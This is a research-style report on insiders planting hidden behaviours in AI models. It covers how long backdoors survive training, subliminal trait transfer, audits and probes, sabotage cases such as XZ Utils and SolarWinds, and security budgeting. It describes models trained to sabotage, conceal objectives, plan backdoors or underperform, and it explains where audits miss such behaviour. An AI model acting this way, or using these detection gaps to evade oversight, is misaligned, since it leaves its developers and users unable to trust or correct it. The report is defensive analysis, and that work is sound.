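| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | Survived as a consistent bias | Probably not |

The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the text, about a million tokens, was poisoned. Ordinary safety training overwrote the third behaviour, which conflicts with Hubinger's result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, because they were trained on only about 5% of the text used in a full training run for that family of models.

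The biased preference is the most relevant of the four for an insider. It affects anyone who asks about the targeted subject, and it crudely resembles a secret loyalty. But a model that recommends one brand of printer is very different from a model that looks for ways to help a principal.

A later replication makes the 2024 result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five altered models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion, which repeated a hateful sentence whenever a trigger appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and failed on the other four. The same kind of training removed the backdoors from three models that other researchers had built, with little damage to their abilities.

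It is unclear what determined whether the backdoor survived. The result depended on details of how the backdoor was inserted and on which model received it, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. Backdoors seemed, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller models in this replication, while replications by other people suggested the opposite. The replicators think making a backdoor survive is harder than a reader of *Sleeper Agents* would assume, though they don't think the paper was wrong.

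### Survival through further ordinary training

The replicators also trained the models to talk like pirates, which had nothing to do with safety. This removed the backdoor from all three large models and mostly removed it from one of the small ones. Nothing they tried worked on the last model without doing too much damage to its other abilities.

The researchers suspect that the pirate voice spread to prompts containing the trigger. When the team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In other runs, most of which used the ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned as the same training continued. A company that tested its model while the backdoor was absent would have concluded that it had been removed.

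In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, one backdoor at first faded faster than another under clean training but was later the stronger of the two. Real backdoor removal seems much less regular than the constant yearly rate, m, in the formula for an insider's expected gain.

Tests of crude backdoors may also be a poor guide to how long carefully designed ones last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary backdoors weaken over repeated updates, but those designed to last can persist. These results give a company that suspects an alteration good reason to return to a clean checkpoint, even though it would be cheaper to keep training and hope the alteration wears away.

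### Passing into a newly trained model

When a company trains a new model on an older model's text, the older model is called the teacher and the newer one the student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. Their teacher was biased towards a particular animal, and the student learned the same preference from the teacher's data even after the team had removed any explicit reference to the animal.

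*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. In their theory, if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions each step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about. A student that starts from different weights lacks this alignment, which would explain why they found no transfer.

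Tang and colleagues then tested that limit on small open models. They trained student models on number sequences written by teacher models that had a favourite animal. For every condition, they also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
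|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it mattered a great deal in these tests. In a second family of models, students that were the same model as the teacher beat every control in 86% of runs, compared with 37% for students with different starting weights and training text.

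*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in all eight of its comparisons, a student with a different origin picked up the trait at least as strongly as one that shared the teacher's starting weights. One of the students came from an independently trained model with different data and a different design, and shared only the method of splitting text into tokens with the teacher. The paper attributes the result to models trained on similar text arranging their tokens in similar ways, which allows some traits to pass between them. This differs from the mechanism Cloud described, which depends on the starting weights.

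It is therefore unclear how large the protection is. A company that builds several variants on one base model should assume that traits can pass among them. If it starts a new base from scratch and trains it on an old model's text, the risk is probably lower, but not low enough to ignore. These studies tested simple preferences, mostly for animals, and none showed a model passing on anything like loyalty to a person.

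Removing visible signs of a trait from text may not stop the trait from passing to a model trained on that text. In *A balloon effect* (2026), two teacher models with opposite preferences wrote numbers that differed in their average first digit. Evening out that difference left the transfer at 104% of its original size. A control that evened out something unrelated left it at 83%, and the gap between the two could be chance. A wider ban on what the teachers could write cut the transfer to 26%. Labelling each text with the model that wrote it avoids the need to guess which pattern carries the trait.

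### What anyone has measured at frontier scale

The evidence from large models is strongest for survival through safety training. Hubinger's team used Claude models, including one equivalent to Claude 2, a leading model of 2023. Most of the evidence on ordinary training comes from the replication's Llama models, which had at most 70 billion weights. The three follow-ups to Cloud's work used models with a few billion weights or fewer. None of these studies altered a frontier model of 2026.

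Two limited pieces of evidence come from larger models. One is OpenAI's accidental goblin habit, which reached the training data for GPT-5.5. The other is from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), for which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. One variant, given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to insert backdoors. The researchers say this may be a case of subliminal learning, because the training answers came from a model with secret instructions that were removed before training. However, the teacher and student were nearly the same model, so the case isn't evidence about whether such behavior would carry over to a new base model.

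Frontier companies could settle much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs, in different amounts, and check at the end which ones still work. This would give a company its own estimate of m and give auditors known targets to practise on.

### Who found a hidden objective, and with what access

The reference case for detection is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in post-training and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

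Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages through its programming interface, and it failed, according to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that the methods from the game later informed Anthropic's audits of its production models.

The successful teams could look inside the model, but they also had its training data, and Maxim AI attributes their success to documents they found there about the scoring flaws. The game involved only four teams, and it shows that good access helped but not which part of that access was responsible.

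Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reran the game with AI agents in place of people. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fix on an early guess. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so it warns that the success rates may not carry over to other models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditing models for secret loyalties by questioning them caught little, while checking the training data worked well.

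### Reading the model's internals

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of questioning, which is that a model may produce harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. A probe is meant to avoid this problem by reading the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt.

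MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built very simple probes in 2024 and tried them on Hubinger's models. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction, d. For any new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is

s = d · a

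which measures how far the activations point in that direction. A high score means that the model is probably about to misbehave.

The probe built from this one question ranks a random prompt that triggers the bad behaviour above a random prompt that doesn't 99.3% of the time. The same method worked on several base models and with different triggers, whether the bad behaviour was writing insecure code or insults. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe found no difference between the prompts, as it should.

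The team was surprised by how easy detection was, and suspicious of the result. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The difference between safe and dangerous prompts was so prominent inside these models that almost any sensible method would have found it, and the team thought this might be a side effect of how the backdoors were inserted. They said it was an open question whether a model that had become deceptive in some other way would show the same signal.

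The probe also works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it can't reveal a trigger that nobody has sent. That makes it more useful for monitoring a live system than for an audit before release. False alarms could still be a burden during monitoring. If the threshold were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, a service with 10 million prompts a day would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily.

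Later work has mostly supported this caution. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It found that probes were useful but fragile and prone to error, and that no single method solved the problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily a hidden behaviour can be read from a model's internals depends strongly on how researchers trained it in. A probe that works on one laboratory's test models may therefore fail on a model altered by an insider.

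A different approach compares changes in the weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to recover a trait inherited from a teacher when nobody knows what the trait is. The teacher writes several datasets, and the auditor trains a separate copy of the same base model on each. For any direction in which the weights could move, the auditor measures how far each copy moved, c₁ to cₘ, and calculates

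ρ = variance of c / (mean of c)²

A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should shift every copy by about the same amount, giving a low ρ, while the effect of a real skill should depend more on the dataset, giving a high ρ. For example, three copies that moved 4, 5 and 6 units have a ρ of 0.03, while three that moved 1, 5 and 9 units have a ρ of 0.43. The method requires a working copy of the suspected teacher.

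### The newest audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of auditing tools so far. The researchers released 56 altered models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about what was wrong.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write a wide variety of text openings, which the altered model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading the models' internals helped less, raising the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models and making almost no difference on another.

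The auditors in the game by Marks and colleagues were mostly human experts who could also search the training data, so this result does not necessarily contradict theirs. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that their agent often failed to use good evidence from its tools. A stronger agent might get more out of the same tools.

How the behaviour was put into the model affected detection more than almost anything else. The best tool succeeded 87% of the time on the easiest group of models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest. These figures make auditing look easier than it is, because every model had something to find and one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. A company auditing a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would have to investigate the other nine guesses as well.

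Treutlein and colleagues gave an auditor two hours to judge five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them saboteurs and two clean, with the help of about 2,100 test conversations from an automated agent. The auditor classified all five correctly. It put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model.

The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but lost it when condensing thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. This is the most realistic test of detection here, since it used a recent production model and a light version of the company's real audit. However, an insider would presumably train a saboteur to hide, and these had no such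 training.

### Whether lasting alterations are harder to find

The supposed trade-off between a quick change and a lasting one depends on the assumption that whatever helps an alteration survive also helps hide it. *Sleeper Agents* offers some support for this: adversarial training left the backdoor in place and made it harder to trigger by accident. Yet in another study, a probe built from one yes-or-no question identified the dangerous prompts in the same models almost perfectly. The backdoor was equally durable in both studies, but the auditors had different access to the models.

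Results were also mixed across the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted. The gibberish survived and could not be seen without its trigger. The biased preferences also survived, but anyone who asked the right question could have noticed them. The attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed but still left a trace, because the trigger often made the answers incoherent. A company therefore has to estimate durability and detectability separately.

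The longer an alteration lasts, the more time auditors have to find it. If auditors find it at a yearly rate q and routine updates remove it at a yearly rate m, the chance that they find it before it is removed is q/(q + m). With q at 0.5, an alteration that would last two years on average (m = 0.5) has a 50% chance of discovery, and one that would last ten years (m = 0.1) has an 83% chance. To bring the ten-year alteration's risk back down to 50%, the insider would have to cut q fivefold, to 0.1.

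Extra time helps less if the auditors keep repeating the same test. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, as the average in *AuditBench* might suggest, five audits would find 89% of alterations. But if the tools always found the same 35.5% of alterations and missed the rest, four more audits would find nothing new. The *AuditBench* results fall between these two cases, since the agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and another in only 17. A company should therefore spend the extra time on different methods and kinds of access.

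An insider who plants a lasting alteration also risks detection by tools that don't exist yet. The alterations in Hubinger's models survived the standard safety training of early 2024, but probes that exposed the models came out the same year. Auditors can use a new tool on an old model only if the company has kept the weights.

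## How long past sabotage took to work and to be found

Researchers who plant a backdoor know when they planted it and what it does. A real saboteur also has to get access and go unnoticed until the sabotage takes effect, and documented cases give some idea of how long that takes. One of the cases below disrupted AI training, and the others concern ordinary software. None involved giving a language model a hidden loyalty.

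### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) provides the main theory of these delays. It defines subversion as secretly exploiting a system's weaknesses to turn it against its owner. Examples include a spy who takes a job at a factory and damages the machinery, and a hacker who cuts off a city's electricity. Subversion takes few resources because it uses the victim's own equipment, but it usually fails once the victim finds out.

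The need for secrecy limits what a saboteur can do. Learning how a target system works takes time, which limits speed. Reaching more machines gives more people a chance to notice, which limits the intensity of the effect. Saboteurs also control only the parts of the system they understand, so the rest may react unexpectedly. Maschmeyer argues that improving speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two, and that nobody can maximise all three. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was powerful and carefully aimed, but it took five years to develop.

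Prompt edits and poisoned pre-training data seem to involve similar trade-offs. But an insider has a head start, because hackers spend much of their time getting in and learning the system. According to a Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book, hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion, which relied heavily on people inside the target.

### The evidence from Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine and attributes all of them to groups backed by Russia.

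| Operation | Months from start to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | Computers failed for up to 20 hours; staff restored them before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 | About 230,000 people lost power, for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 | Malware disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and hit organisations in 65 countries |
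| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 | Malware locked the systems of about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

Only NotPetya did measurable strategic damage, cutting Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. It also got out of control, hit Russia's state oil company and led to American sanctions. The same hackers then spent twice as long on BadRabbit and kept it contained, but it achieved almost nothing.

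The power-grid cases support the theory less clearly. The operation with the longest preparation caused the shorter of the two blackouts because the hackers made a basic error. Maschmeyer still rates it the most severe of the five operations because the malware could in theory have damaged equipment, so "intensity" partly means what the hackers hoped to achieve. Both preparation times, 19 and 31 months, are counted from May 2014, so the second is a weak test of whether a more ambitious attack takes longer. Four of the five operations came from one group, and none tested the prediction that speed alone reduces intensity and control.

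The most useful finding for a defender is that every electricity company affected by the 2015 blackout had discovered the intruders months earlier, and none reported the discovery or acted on it. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success mainly to luck.

### Healey's objection

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) accepts the trade-offs but thinks they apply to most military operations, and would add secrecy as a fourth variable. His more damaging criticism is that an attack on one supplier can reach thousands of customers, and such attacks may be far more useful than the single-target attacks researchers usually study. Examining incidents one at a time also misses the combined effect of many small ones.

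His main example is the SolarWinds compromise, which gave Russian intruders access to 18,000 organisations. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that a larger scale brings a greater risk of losing control. Maschmeyer also said that the theory doesn't apply to SolarWinds, because it covers only operations that interfere with the target and SolarWinds was espionage.

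The excluded cases include the kind of alteration an insider might well prefer. An AI company supplies one model to millions of people, and someone who wanted that model to leak information or slant its advice would, like a spy, gain most if nobody ever noticed an effect. The theory is a better guide to sabotage whose effects are eventually noticed, such as making a model fail during a crisis.

### The ByteDance intern

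The clearest case of an insider interfering with AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Tian Keyu was an intern there from 2021 until August 2024, when the company dismissed him for tampering with a research team's training runs, according to ifeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The tampering affected projects to develop models that generate images and video. The reports describe disruption and don't describe any attempt to make a model serve someone's interests.

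Accounts conflict on how long the tampering lasted. Tian said in a podcast in October 2026 that he had stopped another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, out of anger at how that intern treated colleagues. ByteDance's internal notice put the tampering in June and July 2024. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) reports that five named former colleagues say it ran from March to July. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that the colleagues' statement is one side's account and that Tian had not yet answered its details.

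ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) sets out the colleagues' version. The trouble began in a small research project and then moved to a video model called Goku, which was receiving more of the company's resources. The faults came and went, and the team could not tell whether to blame the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. On 30 July, someone investigating a failed run happened to find altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's own folder.

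If the colleagues are right, the team spent more than four months dealing with the effects but identified a suspect only about a day after finding the altered code. The colleagues also say Tian attended the meetings held to find the fault. A company that suspects tampering should therefore give part of the investigation to people who had no access to the affected system.

The legal consequences have been modest so far. ByteDance sued Tian, its former intern, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, while maintaining that its official projects were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*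 (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a ruling that also ordered Tian to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his intern pay plus some legal costs, so the award and the forfeited wages may overlap.

By then, investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company, valuing it at $200 million. Dismissal and a lawsuit did not end his career, so the penalty L in the formula for an insider's expected gain may be smaller for a sought-after researcher than it first seems. However, one civil case in China is weak evidence of what an American prosecutor would do.

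### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in October 2021 and did useful work for more than two years. In 2022, other accounts with almost no history pressed the project's overstretched volunteer maintainer to share control. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its maker run commands on a very large number of servers.

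Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. The altered versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, whose publishers quickly withdrew them, and nobody has shown that anyone used the backdoor.

The backdoor was in circulation for less than five weeks, after about 28 months of preparation. The saboteur may have been short of time. In late February, the developers of another program accepted a change that would have closed the route the backdoor depended on, and in March Jia Tan urged a Linux publisher to adopt the new version. If the saboteur hurried, the slow login would fit Maschmeyer's claim that moving faster reduces control.

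Jia Tan was not an employee but resembled an insider, because the project had given real authority to someone nobody had met. In the months after the discovery, nobody publicly linked the name to a real person. An AI company checks its employees' identities, which should stop an invented person but not a state's recruit with genuine papers. The long wait fits Axelrod and Iliev's model.

### SolarWinds

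SolarWinds makes software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Its investigators traced a break-in at the company to September 2019. That autumn the intruders tested whether they could change the product, and in late March 2020 customers began to receive an update containing a backdoor. The update carried a valid SolarWinds signature because the intruders had altered it before the company signed it. In June they removed their code from the company's machines, but customers still had copies.

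FireEye, a security firm that used SolarWinds software, discovered the intrusion. Its staff investigated an alert that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account and learned that the employee hadn't done it. They eventually traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds update, and FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. The US Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic in May from a server running the software, but neither it nor the outside experts it consulted found the cause.

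In April 2021, the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions. There is no public evidence that an employee helped. The case resembles an insider attack only in that the tampering happened inside the supplier's production process.

By Healey's figures, the intruders exploited just over a hundred of the 18,000 organisations they could reach. Their restraint suggests that scale endangers secrecy, as Maschmeyer argues, even in a case he leaves out. But Healey is right about how much they gained, because one alteration gave them months of access to valuable targets.

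### What each discovery depended on

| Case | Insider? | From access to first harmful change | From harmful change to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Yes | Over two years | About 4½ months by the colleagues' account; up to two by the company's | Chance during a repair, then login records |
| XZ Utils | Resembled one | About 28 months | Under 5 weeks | One user's curiosity about a slow login |
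| SolarWinds | None known | Nearly 7 months | About 8½ months | A routine alert at a customer, then a long investigation |

SolarWinds is the only one of these cases where the long preparation clearly benefited the intruders, who wanted information and could get it without causing visible damage. The unauthorised edit that made Grok talk about South Africa took effect at once, and users noticed within hours.

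No routine check of the altered software exposed any of these cases. The people who found them were investigating a failed run, a slow login and an unfamiliar phone, and had the time and skill to keep going. A company can rely less on luck by setting a deadline for explaining faults. For example, if a training problem is still unexplained after two weeks, a security team could take over and treat it as possible tampering.

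Automatic comparison would also have helped. The altered code on ByteDance's machine differed from the normal version. The XZ release did not fully match the project's public source code, and the SolarWinds update did not match the source code its programmers had written. A company can rebuild software from its source and compare the result with what it is about to release. Large training runs cannot be repeated exactly enough for this, but a company can compare the training code and data with approved copies.

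### The cases nobody has found

The average delay in known cases is a misleading estimate of how long tampering usually lasts, because it excludes cases that are still hidden. Nobody can count those cases, and they probably include the best-concealed ones.

Suppose that saboteurs had made one alteration a month for the past five years, that nothing removed these alterations, and that each would take ten years on average to find. If the chance of discovery were constant, investigators would have found about 13 of the 60 by now. Those 13 would have taken about 18 months on average to find, because the slower discoveries would not have happened yet. An estimate based only on the known cases would be less than a sixth of the true average.

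The Ukrainian cases have a similar bias. Blackouts and destroyed data attract attention, whereas slightly worse advice from a computer system might not. Companies also keep some incidents private. ByteDance did not confirm that it had dismissed an intern until posts about the case had spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024).

Known cases can still show what is possible. In the SolarWinds case, a signed product carried a backdoor for more than eight months while security specialists used it. The warnings that the electricity companies and the Justice Department missed are also informative, no matter how many other cases remain hidden, because investigators now know what evidence those organizations had.

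A company that plants harmless alterations as a test knows how many its staff missed. For alterations it did not plant, it could estimate the number missed with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Two teams search the same systems separately for unapproved changes. If one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 different changes between them, so about six probably remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same changes, so they should use different search methods. The estimate is also unreliable when there are very few changes to find, so it is better suited to measuring how well a company controls unapproved changes in general than to counting secret loyalties.

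## How to divide security spending between frequent small harms and rare large ones

A company has to set its security budget without knowing how much tampering it has missed. A sensible rule is to spend each extra dollar where it prevents the most expected loss. The expected yearly loss from a type of harm is how often it happens per year multiplied by what it costs each time, so a rare large harm can justify more spending than a frequent small one.

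### An invented example

Suppose insiders tamper with the live system once every two years on average, and each incident causes a loss of 2 units. The expected loss is 1 unit a year. Suppose also that tampering with training data has a 1% chance of happening each year but would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Its expected loss is 10 units a year.

The company can choose between two equally priced controls. One stops 80% of live-system tampering and saves 0.8 units a year, while the other stops only 20% of data tampering but saves 2 units a year. The data control is the better purchase unless the yearly chance of data tampering is below 0.4%.

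Real prices would differ, and reviewing prompt edits is probably much cheaper than checking all training data. If reviewing prompt edits cost a fifth as much, it would save twice as much per dollar spent and should come first.

Returns also diminish. If each purchase of data protection stops 20% of the remaining tampering, the first five save 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82 units a year, and the sixth would save 0.66. So even if both controls cost the same, the company should buy the live-system control after five purchases of data protection.

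The cost of a live-system incident, 2 units, is an average, and an insider who waits for a critical week could do far more damage. If one incident in 200 cost 1,000 units, the average would rise to about 7. The live-system control would then save 2.8 units a year, more than the data control. It starts to save more than the data control once about one incident in 330 is that severe, so a company should consider the worst damage a prompt edit could do before treating it as a small harm.

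The answer also depends on whose losses count. If customers and the public bore 900 of the 1,000 units, a company that counted only its own losses would value the data control at 0.2 units a year and choose the other control. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead to enough investment in any of these defences. They want the US government to organise exercises in which expert teams attack AI companies' systems, and to publish voluntary security standards.

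### When a blocked insider tries something else

A control may also push an insider towards another route, an effect criminologists call displacement. In the example, each blocked attempt on the live system prevents 2 units of harm, but each one that leads to successful data tampering instead causes 1,000. If more than 1 in 500 blocked attempts led to successful tampering, the live-system control would increase total harm. In the other direction, even if every insider blocked by the data control edited a prompt instead, that control would lose only 0.2% of its benefit.

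One in 500 is a low threshold, but many insiders can't switch. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders are limited to their own access and expertise. Someone who edits prompts may not be allowed to change training data, and a contractor who labels data may not have access to the prompt. Planting a lasting behaviour also takes skill, and even researchers with full control of a model have found the results unpredictable. An aggrieved employee who wants quick revenge is also unlikely to wait months for a training run.

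Suppose 10% of blocked insiders can also change training data, 20% of those have the skill, 20% of the skilled ones are willing to wait and risk a heavier penalty, and 30% of their attempts succeed. About 1 in 830 blocked attempts would then lead to successful data tampering, which would cancel 60% of the control's saving. But people with access to training data usually work with it, so many more of them may have the skill. If 80% did, the rate would be about 1 in 210 and the control would do more harm than good.

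The company can reduce this risk by separating permissions. If only 1% of the people who could edit prompts could also change training data, the rate would fall to about 1 in 2,100, even with the higher skill level. Protecting the data better would also help, because fewer of the displaced attempts would succeed.

Nobody seems to have measured how often insiders at AI companies switch routes, and the known cases are little help. The second unauthorised edit to Grok came three months after the first and used the same route, which was evidently still open. At ByteDance, according to the colleagues, the tampering moved from a small project to a larger one, but no control had forced the change. An insider recruited by a state is the most likely to switch, because they have expert help and time to wait.

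Blocking an attempt also gives the company a chance to identify the person behind it. If the company identified and removed half the insiders it blocked, the saving would vanish only if 1 in 250 of the others switched successfully. Identifying them requires a record of refused changes and someone who reads it. Most refused changes will be honest mistakes, so the company should ask the person about the change before accusing them.

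### Controls that cover several routes

A control that covers every route leaves a blocked insider with fewer alternatives. In the table, "yes" means that a control helps against a route but does not necessarily close it.

| Control | System prompt | Weights in service | Post-training data | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; nobody can review every document |
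| Tamper-evident logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insider-threat programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not against outsiders |
| Publishing the prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checksums of the weights | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data filters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model audit | No | Only if the audited model is the one in service | Yes | Yes |

A tamper-evident log is a record that shows any later alteration. An insider-threat programme deals with people rather than files. Its parts include background checks for high-risk roles, a process for reviewing worrying behaviour, and a confidential channel for employees who think someone is trying to recruit or coerce them (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

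Such a programme also covers threats unrelated to altering a model. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September 2026, and TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports the arrest that followed. No check on prompts, weights or data would have found that device. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

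If a shared control fails, it exposes every route at once. An administrator who could rewrite the central log could hide a prompt edit as easily as a poisoned dataset. Checksums and published prompts cover less, but they still work if the log fails, so a company shouldn't drop them to save money.

### What cannot wait

Some controls are easy to add later. A company could probably require a second person's approval for prompt edits within weeks, and the rule would protect every later edit. Training records are hard to add later, because nobody can reliably reconstruct who changed a dataset or what it contained. If a company trains a base model in 2027, starts keeping records in 2028 and builds products on the old base until 2029, it will have no records for part of those products' training.

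Forethought similarly argues that if research showed defenders can win only when a company records all its training data, companies might need to start building the infrastructure well before the danger arrived. A company can save the data and the history of changes now and decide later how much to spend on searching them. Those records would also deter insiders who expect an update to erase the evidence.

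Anthropic's experience in April 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive late repairs can be. The company was producing training environments, the tasks a model practises on during post-training, faster than it could check them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company froze all changes to these environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. Even with the new checks, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms. The company described these as quality problems and did not suggest sabotage, but a deliberate fault would have joined the same backlog of unchecked environments.

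Controls on live systems can also take months to build. In April, Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype that could show which set of weights had produced a given output, and it finished in September. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the prototype was meant to counter very sophisticated attackers who might modify a model after training. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless fault.

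Long projects compete with urgent ones for the same people. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a study of extreme security measures by four and a half months so that staff could work on general hardening. It expected the hardening to bring larger safety benefits, and after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The postponement is an example of the spending rule. But something more urgent will nearly always come up, so the same reasoning could delay training records indefinitely unless they have a fixed start date.

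### What each view would buy first

A company that wants to protect the live system first would begin with two-person approval and signed copies of the prompt and weights. A company more worried about training data would begin with write-once storage and a provenance record. A company preparing for models that train their successors would begin with logs of what people ask its most capable models to do and an archive of retired models.

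Under all three views, a company would need a tamper-evident record of who did what, so it could build that before deciding which view is right. It could then add cheap prompt controls, which save a lot for their price, and storage for training data, which has a long lead time. The choice of view mainly affects how to divide money between expensive filters, repeated audits and outside checks by rival models.

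Banerjee and Aarne want companies to invest in four layers of defense at once. The first three are secure infrastructure, checks on data and audits of finished models. In the fourth, which they call AI control, the company assumes that a model may already be compromised, so it monitors the model's actions, limits what it may do alone and runs it where it can do less damage. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped and think none gives complete protection.

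Suppose the four layers miss 50%, 70%, 60% and 70% of alterations. If their misses are independent, only about 15% of alterations escape all four. If the well-hidden alterations that get past the strongest layer also get past the other three, 50% escape, and the three weaker layers add nothing. As with repeated audits, the company gains most from layers that miss different alterations.

The layers can also strengthen one another. Banerjee and Aarne point out that model audits benefit from access to the training data, as the auditing experiments suggest, so money spent on preserving data also improves audits. Their argument supports spending something on every layer, but not necessarily a quarter of the budget on each.

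### What developers disclose about insiders

Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most companies. In its February 2026 risk report, it says that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, that staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that it collects security logs centrally. But its security standard does not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", because stopping them would take more investment than the company has made so far.

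Anthropic defines "sophisticated insider" broadly, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. That includes many of the people best placed to swap a model. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard is also mainly about theft. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave the network does not stop someone from altering a model in place.

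The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier companies at roughly level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop insiders and criminal groups but not states. Anthropic's exclusion suggests that this rating overstates protection against well-placed insiders.

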